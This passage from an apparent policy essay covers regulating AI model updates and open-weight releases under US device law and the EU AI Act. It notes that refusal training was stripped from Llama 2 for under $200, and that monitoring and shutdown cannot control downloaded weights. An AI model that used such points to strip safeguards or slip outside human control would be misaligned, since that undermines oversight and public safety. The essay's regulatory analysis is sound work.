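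The tests should also compare each version with the one the regulator approved. Otherwise, small losses could add up over successive updates, as they can under 510(k) clearance. US device law already guards against this for devices with change plans. When a later product uses such a device as its predicate, it must be compared with the version the FDA cleared before the planned changes.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the first assessment. Since most providers assess themselves, they also approve their own plans. For the largest general-purpose models, the Code of Practice requires an updated model report when the reasons for considering the model safe have materially changed, though Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides what is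 material. The Code also normally requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, but a model updated every three weeks could go through eight versions in that time.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for the Act, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes responsible as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. This test spares small firms that adapt a model for their customers. It also generally exempts companies that remove a model's safeguards, because doing so takes only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

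### When anyone can download the weights

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusal training from several versions of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 per model. Developers also can't rely on classifiers, monitoring or shutdown to control downloaded copies of a model, just as they can't with stolen ones.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so withdrawing approval has little effect. Any condition on an open-weight model therefore has to apply before publication. The examiner should test the model without safeguards and after further training for the harmful task, because a hostile user could make both changes. A closed model with the same abilities might reasonably pass because its developer can monitor and restrict its use.

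A condition that applies only to some developers also loses much of its value if others soon publish an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. These estimates are old for this field, and they compare models the public can use, so the lag behind unreleased models like Anthropic's is longer. In August 2026 OpenAI expected that many other models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

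If freely downloadable models were three months behind closed ones, refusing to approve a closed model with dangerous hacking skills would keep those skills from the public for about three months. That could be very useful if software companies spent the time fixing security flaws in their products. The delay would help much less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. The EU's Code of Practice already allows for this problem by exempting developers from its rules on protecting weights from theft if a more capable model is free to download.

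A country has limited power over models published abroad. It can forbid its cloud companies to host a dangerous model and its businesses to sell products built on it, but a determined person can still download the model. The AI Act applies to foreign developers who supply models in the EU, even for free, but a developer without staff or income there has little reason to fear a fine. Unless the main AI-producing countries adopt similar conditions, those of the strictest country will mostly just delay its residents' access to dangerous models.

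### The defence of open release

One of the better arguments for open models also comes from the attack on Hugging Face. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, safeguards blocked the malicious code they needed to examine, so they used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own computers. A rule keeping such models off the internet would have left the company with fewer ways to investigate.

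Open weights also let independent researchers study a model without its developer's permission, and let hospitals or banks use one without sending private data to another company. They protect users from sudden decisions by a company or government. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in response to a letter from the Commerce Department. Neither the company nor the government could have done that to a model people had already downloaded, which is an advantage or a danger depending on the model.

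Defenders of open release argue that regulators should look at the risk a model adds to what people can already do. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The defenders' argument is persuasive for the great majority of open models, which are no more dangerous than others already available, but it fails for the first open model that can, say, break into well-defended networks by itself. A condition could therefore exempt models that add nothing to the dangerous abilities already public, and require an examination only of those that do.

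A developer whose model did go further could start by offering it through its own servers. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it published successively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months while watching for misuse. A few months of closed access would show how people tried to misuse a model while the developer could still withdraw it. Researchers and small companies would have to wait for the weights, but a regulator would have some evidence before the weights were released, which nobody could reverse.
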